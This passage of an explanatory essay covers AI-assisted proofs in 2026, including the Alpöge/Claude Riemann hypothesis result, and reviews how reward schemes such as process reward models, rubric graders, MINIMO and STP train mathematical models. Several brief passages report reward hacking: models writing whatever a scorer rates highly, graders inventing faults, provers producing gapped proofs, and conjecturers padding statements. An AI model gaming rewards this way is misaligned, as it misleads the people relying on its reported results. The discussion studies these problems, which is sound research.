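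McBurnett reports Alpöge as saying that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, Claude and Alpöge proved the most famous open statement in mathematics without the definitions that would make it natural. Abel similarly lacked the concept of a group when he proved that the general quintic can't be solved in radicals.

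### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, again produced with Claude. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines, about 1/220 as many as the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that both versions passed every computer check and prove identical statements.

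Much of the original must therefore have been repetition or detour. Alpöge says that a written-out version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that its first theorem opened by observing that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Cutting such passages shortens a proof without adding an idea.

People can shorten a proof by finding a better lemma and using it a thousand times, which improves how the proof is organised. They can also shorten it by citing more facts from Mathlib, calling automated commands that fill in routine steps, and fitting more onto each line. You can't tell from the line count which they did. Sernau's group also produced a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one. They needed more lines to make the proof easier to follow, so a trainer who simply rewarded short proofs would have favoured the less readable edition.

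Explanations have been slower to appear. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI models. The draft of 22 November, based on the original proof, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. These are gaps in the explanation, since the Lean proof is complete. McBurnett also lists a 45-page outline by Rubinstein of the shortened proof, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that lists the steps it takes on trust.

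On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down in finite time, which came with a human-readable paper as well as a Lean proof. The Riemann hypothesis result was the least digested. In an earlier lecture, quoted by McBurnett, Tao said the most valuable part of the whole process is when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". A shorter file may help people find the right proof, but it could also be a tidier copy of the first proof.

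There is better evidence that the proof contains reusable mathematics. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to another version of the hypothesis, which covers whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems hold. That is some evidence of understanding, in Avigad's sense. If others keep extending the method, the chains of theta lifts could become the start of a theory, even though nobody set out to build one.

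### The judgments made before November

The August essay made the sceptical case before the largest results arrived. It sorted the AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and called them relatively low-hanging fruit. It said no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but predicted that AI would eventually do so, probably sooner rather than later.

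The year's results no longer look like low-hanging fruit. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In August, Maynard said that Claude's approach offered no path to the hypothesis, and he seems to have been right, since Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's October result. But anyone who concluded from his remark that the hypothesis would stay open for many years was shown to be wrong within three months.

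The claim about frameworks has held up better. No specialist has yet pointed to a new framework in any of these proofs. This is fairly good evidence that the unit distance disproof doesn't contain one, because experts can describe how it works. The evidence is much weaker for the Riemann proof, which has been public for only two weeks. Experts can miss a new framework even after studying a proof closely, as Liouville did when he prepared Galois's memoir for publication and missed the importance of groups.

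djbinder's count bears on the other part of the essay's case. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So AI has not relied on counterexamples more than people do. But the count doesn't show how many of the other results needed a new concept, and the essay's second category, known techniques in new places, could cover a great many of them.

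*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist model", in which mathematics advances by settling the problems people have designated as major, with a view of progress as open-ended. djbinder's list is a careful checklist of this kind, so a theory that raised questions nobody had asked before would add nothing to the score.

The 25 Fields medallists who called problem solving a proxy for understanding made a related objection in September. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous ones as a benchmark. The Riemann proof fits their argument very well, because it is certified but experts cannot yet explain it. Before November, one could have replied that solving a problem this deep would surely require explaining the primes.

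Still, an opaque proof is more useful than no proof to people who want to understand the primes. Maynard told 龙 that AI could compress the material until mathematicians can grasp the overall argument, and that a complete human-readable version might exist within a few years. The proxy would then have led to understanding, with a delay. But the medallists can fairly say that a reward given on the day of the proof would have been the same whether or not understanding followed.

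In *A beginning for mathematics*, the Toronto mathematician Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. In September he thought that AI systems were arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. But he advised mathematicians against reorganising their profession around those skills, because models improve faster than universities adapt. Nothing since then proves that AI will build theories. But predictions made in 2026 that a particular weakness would last have mostly been wrong, so Litt's advice looks sensible even if the August essay is still right about frameworks.

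### What the results reveal about training

Even if specialists found a new theory in the Riemann proof, it would be unclear which reward, if any, had produced it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about their models' mathematical results than about how they trained the models. The August essay describes the mathematical abilities as emergent, meaning that they appeared as the models became more capable, without anybody explicitly designing them. The labs probably used outcome rewards on problems with checkable answers, since that is a common way to train models to reason. But the models also learned from a vast body of published mathematics, including theories that people built without such rewards. A new definition could come from imitating how mathematicians write as easily as from being rewarded for proofs.

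The results also depend on how people used the models after training. Torres reports that *Quanta Magazine* compared Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude to the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but guessed that it was some of both. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out that a list of successes does not show how many attempts failed, or how much computing power or human guidance the successes needed.

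When Alpöge steered Claude towards one setting and away from others, he was doing much the same job as an intermediate reward, although he was guiding a search and not adjusting the model's policy. The Riemann proof is therefore a poor test of whether a model with only a fixed, distant goal produces theory as a by-product. The August result is a better test, because the staff offered almost nothing except encouragement. Claude produced what Maynard considered a real idea, but no new framework that anyone has described.

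To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare the mathematics the copies produce. They have done this mostly with much smaller models and much easier mathematics.

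## Process reward models: scoring each step towards a known goal

The most direct way to give a model more feedback is to score its steps as well as its result. A process reward model is a second model that reads a solution and scores each step, and a trainer can use those scores as intermediate rewards. To build one, researchers need many steps labelled good or bad, and they have tried several ways of getting the labels.

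### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers. People then labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of these solutions. They labelled a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They stopped at the first negative step. They mostly saw solutions that the current scoring model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because each of these was certain to contain a mistake that the model had missed.

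The finished model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.6. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem this way solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 solutions per question gave 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% using a scoring model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% taking the most common answer.

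The two scoring models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions and varied only the labels, and step labels again gave better results. They attribute this to easier credit assignment, because step labels show where a solution went wrong.

### Labels from finished attempts

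Human labels are expensive, especially for harder mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically instead. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates this by having a model, called the completer, finish the solution from that step eight times.

The same idea works for proofs if a computer can check the finished attempts. Suppose a model is proving the two-squares theorem and has multiplied out (a² + b²)(c² + d²). The completer tries to finish the proof from there eight times and succeeds six times, so the partial proof has an estimated value of 6/8 = 0.75. The model's next step groups the terms as a²(c² + d²) + b²(c² + d²). This is correct but half undoes the multiplication, and now only two of eight attempts succeed. The estimated value falls to 0.25, so the step scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

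Math-Shepherd leaves out the subtraction. Its "soft" labels would be 0.75 before the bad step and 0.25 after it. Its "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so it would be 1 both times. Math-Shepherd used the hard labels for training because they were more convenient, and found that the soft ones made no substantial difference.

For a trainer, though, the subtraction has a useful property. Let V(sₖ) be the chance of success after k steps, and let the score of step k be Δₖ = V(sₖ) − V(sₖ₋₁). When the attempt is over, V is simply the final reward R, which is 1 or 0. Adding up the scores of all n steps, everything in between cancels:

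Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ = R − V(s₀)

So the step scores add up to the final reward minus the success rate the model started with. A model can't raise its total by adding idle steps, since each scores 0. If a trainer added up the labels without subtracting the previous label from each, ten idle steps at 0.75 would add 7.5 to the total.

These estimates are noisy. With eight continuations before the step and eight after it, the −0.5 above could easily be off by 0.2. On hard problems all eight continuations will usually fail, so a brilliant step gets the same 0 as a useless one. A better completer helps, and Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human judgment. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes using a tree search to build up the labels, which makes them more stable.

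Math-Shepherd's step scores did improve training. A small model, Mistral-7B, went from solving 28.6% of MATH problems to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the trainers scored only whole solutions. Before this training, choosing among the model's solutions by step score gave the right answer on 37.3% of a 500-problem subset, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. But after the training, choosing by step score was less accurate than taking the most common answer, at 41.1% compared with 42.3%. The researchers thought the scoring model was no longer good enough to judge the model it had helped to train.

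### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the model can learn to write whatever the scoring model rates highly, whether or not it is good, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the scoring model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the rest of the training. DeepSeek accepted that step scores are good for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search, but found that in large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

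DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers and the use of a required format. R1-Zero, the version trained this way from the start, solved 95.9% of the same 500 MATH problems with a single attempt at each. It was built on a much newer model than the one Lightman and colleagues used, so the gap between 78.2% and 95.9% doesn't measure the value of either kind of reward. R1-Zero's result still shows that step scores weren't necessary for this kind of problem. DeepSeek added that its failure with process reward models did not prove the approach could never work.

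The first two objections mostly disappear in Lean, where each step is a command and Lean reports whether it works. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses these reports to score each command, then subtracts the average final reward of the group of attempts. If a working command scores 1, a faulty one scores 0, and 4 of 32 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so working commands get +0.875 and faulty ones −0.125. On an easier theorem, where 28 of 32 attempts succeed, working commands get +0.125 and faulty ones −0.875.

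Lean, however, checks whether a step is valid, while Math-Shepherd's labels estimate whether it leads towards the goal. The regrouping that scored −0.5 in the two-squares proof is valid, so Lean would accept it. Lightman and colleagues had asked their labellers to judge both validity and progress.

### Grading the whole proof

Rewarding final answers doesn't work for proofs in ordinary language, because a proof has no final answer to look up. For these, DeepSeek went back to a learned scoring model, but one that scores the whole proof rather than each step. The grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists the faults it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Experts scored a first set of proofs by the same rubric, and the researchers rewarded the grader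 for coming close to the experts' scores.

But a grader could collect the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. So the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults the grader listed were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The grader had been trained to get high ratings from that model, so one would expect some rise anyway.

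The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, provided that it follows the required format. The self-assessment counts for more the closer it is to the grader's score and the better its analysis. If the analysis gets full marks, the rewards come out like this:

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
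|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that can't find a proof therefore does better by reporting that it failed. As the proofs improved, the researchers ran the grader many times on each one and used the checking model to confirm the faults it reported. This automated process entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training.

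DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a great deal of computing power on each problem. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the learned grader. Despite DeepSeek's earlier worry about reward hacking, a learned grader can evidently be good enough to train on, at least for competition problems.

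Others have since adopted the approach. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a very small model with rubric-based rewards, and stresses that the grader has to be fast and agree closely with human marks. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Moshkov, Ge and colleagues trained one of their models with DeepSeek's reward, without the self-assessment part. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

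During the contest, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 model judgments gave it full marks. If each judgment had an independent one-in-two chance of missing a fault, all 16 would miss it in about one in 65,000 faulty proofs. But judgments from similar models aren't independent. Both the system's own graders and a separate jury of models put its total at about 32, two points above the official score. The extra points came from problems 3 and 6, where the official markers gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot", which they could see only because people had marked the same proofs.

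### How far up the method reaches

No work described here has trained a model on step or rubric rewards for research-level proofs, though three papers from 2026 come close.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, have the best answer so far to the shortage of step labels. They asked a model to write each proof step twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. Lean checked the formal version, and the result became the label for the ordinary one. This produced 152,000 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs without human labelling. A small model trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on the human labels from 2023 reached 60.3%.

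That test favours the new labels, because the same procedure produced both. The new labels still gave the higher score on Hard2Verify, an outside benchmark, by 72.8 to 63.1, but the human labels did better on another, ProcessBench, by 83.0 to 74.9. The new labels are also noisy, because a step can fail in Lean even when the mathematics is fine. The researchers removed many such cases, but in each of the two largest classes of error that they kept, another model judged 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took most of their theorems from collections of competition-style problems, and they used the trained model to check and select proofs, not to train a prover.

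Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, used harder problems, from doctoral qualifying exams. They collected 888 proofs written by models and had experts check each one to the end, because the first mistake is often a slip that doesn't matter. General-purpose models were much better at approving valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones. The best overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs but rejected only 55.8% of the invalid ones for the right reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 93.8% of the valid proofs and correctly rejected 35.0% of the invalid ones. Newer models may well do better, but a prover trained against a grader with this bias would learn to write plausible proofs with gaps in them.

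Kong and colleagues trained a more reliable grader on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. It grades each proof eight separate times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Of the other models they tested with this grader, GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 64.5 on undergraduate problems and 48.9 on doctoral ones.

The evidence for actual research comes from 21 proofs that experts had judged, mostly from a challenge called First Proof. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), an AI agent had to write out every step in detail and justify any outside theorem it used. It rejected all ten invalid proofs, while an agent that judged each proof as a whole rejected eight. But it also failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. The improvement was only two proofs, and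 it came from instructions given to the agent, with no training.

In one of the valid proofs that was rejected, the agent did not accept that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that area take this for granted and don't write it down. Conventions like this are part of a theory, but a strict step checker treats them as gaps. DeepSeekMath-V2's rubric is even stricter in one respect. It gives full marks to a proof that cites a published result only if the proof also proves that result. This makes sense for an olympiad, but at research level it would penalise nearly every paper, because much of the purpose of a theory is to let mathematicians use earlier results without proving them again.

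### What a definition would score

At the point in the two-squares proof where six of eight continuations succeed, the model's next step could instead define the Gaussian integers and their norm. The completer then makes eight attempts from there, mostly without using the definition, and again finishes the algebra and succeeds in six. The definition scores 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. If it caused one more attempt to fail, the score would be −0.125.

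Now suppose the problem had been to determine which prime numbers are sums of two squares, and the definition raised the success rate from one in eight to five in eight. The definition would score +0.5, although neither it nor its value to mathematics has changed. A trainer who has fixed the first goal never calculates this score.

Sampling more continuations or using a perfect completer would not change this. The step scores always sum to R − V(s₀), so every successful proof of a theorem from the same starting point gets the same total, whether or not it uses the Gaussian integers.

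The history of the quintic shows what step scores can and cannot reward. An accurate estimate of V would have risen when Lagrange had the idea that Abel's proof later used, giving Lagrange some of the credit that a reward for the final proof denied him. In practice, every continuation by a completer of 1770 would probably have failed, so the estimate would have stayed at 0. After Abel's proof, however, V was already 1 for that goal, so nothing Galois added could have raised it.

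Scoring validity instead of progress leads to the opposite problem. Since Lean accepts any well-formed definition, a model could collect rewards by writing pointless ones.

A grader with a rubric looks more promising, because it doesn't need a known answer. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, imagine a model that would score an attempt at a formal proof on its chance of success, its structure or even its elegance. One could write a similar rubric for definitions. But DeepSeek's grader became trustworthy partly because another model could check whether the faults it listed were real. Someone can check a complaint that a proof divides by zero in line 12 by reading that line, but checking a complaint that a definition is unnatural only produces another opinion. The remaining option is to have a model learn to predict experts' opinions, but these change over time,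 as they did about Galois's work between 1831 and 1846.

### Averaging over many goals

A natural reply is that the trainer should use more than one goal. For each goal g on a list, estimate the chance of success with and without the definition, then average the differences:

score of a definition = average over g of [V_g(with it) − V_g(without it)]

The Gaussian integers would then get credit for helping with the question about primes, even if the model introduced them while proving something else. This is an improvement, and some systems reward lemmas similarly, by how much they help across many proofs. It would also answer the complaint that step scores only divide up one reward, since two proofs of the same theorem could receive different total rewards.

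Scoring a definition this way takes a lot of computation, however. Suppose there are 100 goals, and a definition raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75 on five of them and does nothing for the rest. Its score, the average gain across all 100 goals, is 0.025. Running eight continuations before the definition and eight after it for each goal takes 1,600 continuations, and the random error in the average can still be about as large as the score. Cutting that error to a quarter takes 16 times as many continuations, or 25,600 for one definition. A trainer could run far fewer by trying only goals that seem related to the definition, but choosing those goals already requires judging what the definition is good for.

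A subtler difficulty is that the completer can make a definition's score too low. Today's models already know about the Gaussian integers and can use them whenever they help, so writing the definition down beforehand adds little. If a concept is really new, the completer may fail to see its use, as Liouville did with groups. A fairer test would let the completer practise with the new concept first, but that could require a separate training run for every definition.

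Somebody also has to write the list. The Gaussian integers would score close to 0 on a list of school algebra identities and very well on a list of questions about primes. The weights matter as much as the entries, because a definition that is indispensable for one deep question will score lower than one that helps slightly with fifty routine questions, unless the deep question has more weight. With a good list and good weights, the average would capture much of what a definition is worth. Choosing them is the specification gap again, although agreeing on a list of worthwhile problems may be easier than agreeing on what makes a theory good.

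Even a good list of goals gives no reward for posing new questions, which is part of building a theory. When Galois asked which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots, the question by itself did not make any existing problem easier. A step that only poses a new question changes none of the V_g, so it scores 0 however long the list is. To reward such a step, the trainer would have to let the model add its own goals.

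## MINIMO: an agent that sets itself harder conjectures from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) tests the simplest way to let a model add its own goals, which is to give it no others. Its system, MINIMO (short for Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation), starts with an untrained language model that has seen no mathematics or even English. The system receives the axioms of a subject, makes up statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. It is a small version of Sanderson's program that extends Mathlib for ten years without supervision, except that it starts from axioms instead of Mathlib.

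The MINIMO experiment is small and old by the standards of December 2026. Poesia and colleagues released it in June 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that December, and its proofs are only a few steps long. It is still useful evidence because MINIMO, unlike the models behind the proofs of 2026, had no published mathematics to imitate, so anything it adds to the axioms has to come from its own loop of conjecturing and proving.

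### One round of conjecturing and proving

An untrained language model writes random characters, which hardly ever form a statement. MINIMO therefore restricts what the model can write, using a method called constrained decoding. At each point, a program works out which continuations could still lead to a well-formed statement, and the model chooses among those. After "2 + 1 =", for example, it has to continue with something that stands for a number. This makes every conjecture well-formed from the first round, but conjectures can still be false, such as 2 + 1 = 0.

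The same model then guides the search for a proof, both as the policy and by estimating how promising each partial proof is. The search repeatedly picks a promising partial proof and expands it by looking at what one more step would give. It stops after 1,000 expansions if it hasn't found a proof. A failed search doesn't show whether the conjecture was false or just too hard.

When the search succeeds, MINIMO scores the conjecture's difficulty by how unlikely its proof was under the current policy π. For a proof with steps a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, this comes to

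difficulty = −log π(a₁) − log π(a₂ | a₁) − … − log π(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

MINIMO labels the hardest 10% "hard" and the easiest 50% "trivial". The model trains on the proofs to get better at proving, and on the labelled statements to learn what hard ones look like. In the next round, MINIMO prompts the model for hard statements. The difficulty score is MINIMO's intrinsic reward.

The score changes as the prover improves. Suppose a proof has three steps, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The whole proof has a probability of 0.02, which might put the theorem among the hardest 10%. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the proof's probability becomes 0.32, and the same theorem may now count as trivial. The conjecturer then has to propose different theorems to keep earning the label "hard", and this is how MINIMO produces its own curriculum.

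The labels are relative, however, so every round has a hardest 10%, even if all its conjectures are easy. To know whether the conjectures are getting harder from round to round, a trainer has to score them all with one fixed policy.

### Learning from failed proofs

An untrained prover fails most of the time, and a failure would normally teach it nothing, as in the groups of 32 failed attempts that left He and colleagues' model unchanged. MINIMO gets round this by changing the goal after the attempt, which is called hindsight relabelling. Poesia and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to prove 2 + 1 = 0. It can't, but along the way it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 3 is S(2). The axioms of addition then give

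2 + S(0) = S(2 + 0) = S(2) = 3

These steps fail to prove 2 + 1 = 0, but they correctly prove 2 + 1 = 3, so MINIMO trains on them as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. MINIMO also gives the new statement a difficulty score, which makes it an example for the conjecturer too.

This can multiply the training data. If the agent proves 20 of 200 conjectures and ten per cent of proved statements count as hard, the conjecturer has only two hard examples to learn from. If each of the 180 failed searches also yields ten provable statements, there are 1,820 proved statements, of which 182 are hard.

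When Poesia and colleagues turned relabelling off, the agent drifted towards easy conjectures. Some of its statements had the conclusion 0 = 0, which is true whatever the assumptions. This is probably to be expected with a weak prover, which mostly succeeds on trivial statements. The conjecturer then trains on those statements and writes more of them. Prompting it for hard statements doesn't help much when it has trained on hardly any.

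Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced relabelling in 2017 for robots, where an arm that pushes an object to the wrong place has at least learned how to push it there. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) object that the statements a theorem prover happens to reach are mostly easier than the ones it was aiming at, so relabelling speeds up training but the difficulty of the original problems still limits final performance. The objection applies less to MINIMO, which writes new targets in every round, but it does mean that relabelling alone would not have made the conjectures harder.

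### What five rounds achieved

Poesia and colleagues ran MINIMO on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic and group theory. In each run, the agent wrote only 1,000 conjectures, in five rounds of 200, not counting the relabelled ones. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9.

These proofs are tiny, but the added steps make them much harder to find by search. If there were ten possible moves at each step, there would be 1,000 sequences of three steps and a billion of nine. A prover that finds a nine-step proof within 1,000 expansions must have learned which moves to try.

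Longer proofs of the agents' own conjectures could be misleading, because the conjecturer might have found a family of statements that happens to suit the prover. So the researchers also tested the agents on theorems written by people. Some came from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The paper's main text counts 35 of these, but its appendix lists 30. The others were ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an online game in which players prove basic facts of arithmetic from the axioms. The agents got better at these theorems over the rounds without training on them. This is the best evidence that using difficulty as an intrinsic reward taught them something that applies beyond their own conjectures. However, neither set tests group theory, where the paper reported the growth in proof length.

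Kleene's statements are easy for a logician but can be surprisingly awkward to prove from bare axioms. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) reused 30 of them in a system with three axioms and one rule of inference. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, proved about 23% of them with one attempt each at its high reasoning setting. Their agent, which like MINIMO started without any human mathematics, found proofs of 30%. MINIMO worked in a different formal system, so its results can't be compared with these figures, but the figures suggest that its test was harder than the statements look.

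### Harder statements without deeper ideas

MINIMO searched for statements with unlikely proofs, and the easiest way to make a proof unlikely is to make it long. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) describe the resulting conjectures as longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

A made-up example in a group shows how this works. Let e be the identity, the operation that changes nothing, so that a·e = a and e·a = a. Now consider this conjecture:

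If a·a = b, then (a·e)·(b·e) = (e·b)·a.

A person crosses out every e and sees a·b = b·a, which is already one of MINIMO's axioms for groups, so the assumption that a·a = b was never needed. A prover that applies one axiom at a time has to remove three e's and then swap a and b. If the policy gives each of these four steps a probability of 1/2, the proof's probability is 1/16. Adding two more e's to the statement would lower it to 1/64 and raise the difficulty score, although the mathematics would be the same.

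Training partly counteracts this. The prover soon learns to remove an e whenever it sees one, so the conjecturer gains less from each e. But it still gains something, because even if the policy gives each removal a probability of 0.9, a proof that needs 20 removals has a probability of only about 0.12.

The score is flawed because it can rate a long routine proof as about as hard as a short one that needs an unusual idea. Ten routine steps at 1/2 each give a proof a probability of 1 in 1,024. A one-step proof that depends on an idea the policy would try once in 1,000 times gets almost the same difficulty, though a mathematician would care a great deal about the difference. The score would even reward Barkeshli and colleagues' silly system that joins true statements with "and". If the policy finds proofs of A and B with probability 1/10 each, it will prove "A and B" with a probability of around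 1/100, so the combined statement counts as harder than either part.

The score can also rank valuable statements too low. For example, the norm of a product of two Gaussian integers equals the product of their norms. This has a short proof by direct calculation, so with a competent prover the score would label it "trivial", along with half of the other statements the prover had proved.

Later systems tried to stop the padding while keeping the difficulty reward. Dong and Ma threw out conjectures whose proofs were unusually short for the length of the statement. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw the problem return in much longer training runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, they also had a language model score how relevant and cleanly stated each conjecture was. Chen and Li proposed a way to favour conjectures that are less like one another.

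It isn't always obvious what counts as padding, however. One of the three axioms that Ota and colleagues gave their agent is

(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

where the arrow means "implies". Among the theorems their agent discovered and kept was

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

This is the same axiom with an unused assumption D inserted. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the agent's theorems, it used this one and one other to prove A → (¬A → B) (anything follows from a contradiction), which it had failed to prove without them. Such a bare system has no convenient way to carry an extra assumption through an argument, and this theorem provides one. One success after one failure could be luck. Still, a person tidying up the list would probably delete this theorem, and a filter for unused assumptions would have removed it, which might have been a mistake.

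### A fixed stock of axioms and definitions

MINIMO does not add the theorems it proves to its library. Training on a proof makes the policy more likely to use the same steps again, but the next proof still has to start from the axioms. A mathematician who worked this way would have to re-derive the quadratic formula every time they needed it.

This quickly makes proofs harder to find. Suppose a result takes five steps to prove and a later proof uses it four times. That part of the later proof takes 20 steps without a library and four with one. If the policy gets each step right with probability 0.8, its chance of completing that part is about 1% without the library and 41% with it. The difficulty score makes the problem worse by giving the conjecturer credit for the repetition, since the later theorem looks harder than it would if the agent could cite the result.

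Without a library, the agent also has no reason to prefer a theorem that will be useful later. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changed this in MINIMO itself by testing whether a theorem is reused in later proofs and makes them more likely to succeed. Ota and colleagues' agent likewise turns some of its discoveries into lemmas.

MINIMO also could not define anything. The program that keeps its conjectures well-formed allows only the symbols it was given at the start. In arithmetic, the agent could in principle stumble on a statement about prime numbers, but it would have to spell out what a prime is each time, which would make the statement longer and its proof less likely. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) points out this restriction and presents FERMAT, a system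 that can create new definitions.

In group theory, the agent started with an abstract definition like Cayley's, so people had already made the most important choice for it. Its axioms were also narrower than Cayley's because they required that a·b = b·a. This excluded the group of the general quintic and the group of six reorderings of three objects, where the result of doing two reorderings can depend on which comes first. The answer to Galois's question about which equations can be solved depends on how far a group is from having a·b = b·a throughout, and an agent that takes this equation as an axiom can never notice that it sometimes fails.

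A person could have given MINIMO better axioms or targets. p-doom's *Goal-Conditionally Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, a small extension of MINIMO's code, steers the agent towards problems that people choose and reports that the agent solves them meaningfully faster. That is a sensible way to train a prover, but it returns the choice of questions to people.

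## STP and AlphaProof: training on generated problems of graded difficulty

When people choose the theorems, a system can still generate its own practice problems. In the method that He and colleagues use, the model learns nothing from a group of 32 attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every attempt's score then equals the group's average. So a theorem that the model proves 999 times in 1,000 is as useless for training as one it proves once in 1,000. The useful problems lie in between, and they change as the model improves, so the system needs new ones.

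STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof try to generate such problems on a much larger scale than MINIMO did. Both start from models already trained on a great deal of mathematics, and both aim to prove theorems written by people.

### STP's barely provable conjectures

Dong and Ma trained STP on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 distinct Lean statements without proofs. The usual method, expert iteration, has a model attempt every statement, trains it on the proofs that work, and repeats, but progress soon stalls. In an experiment with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, the model had proved 11.4% of the statements, and only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the rest worked, or about one in 19,000.

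STP adds a conjecturer, which is the same model in a second role. It receives a theorem, its proof and one lemma from that proof, and writes a new, related statement. For its initial training, Dong and Ma searched existing proof libraries for pairs of theorems in the same file whose proofs use the same lemma, and trained the model to write the second theorem when shown the first.

In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at every conjecture and at every LeanWorkbook statement it hasn't yet proved. STP then chooses which conjectures to train the conjecturer on:

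1. Keep a conjecture only if between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeeded. This is what "barely provable" means.
2. Keep it only if a successful proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received. Otherwise the conjecture may have little to do with the original theorem.
3. Remove the fifth of the remaining conjectures with the shortest proofs for the length of their statements, to discourage padding.
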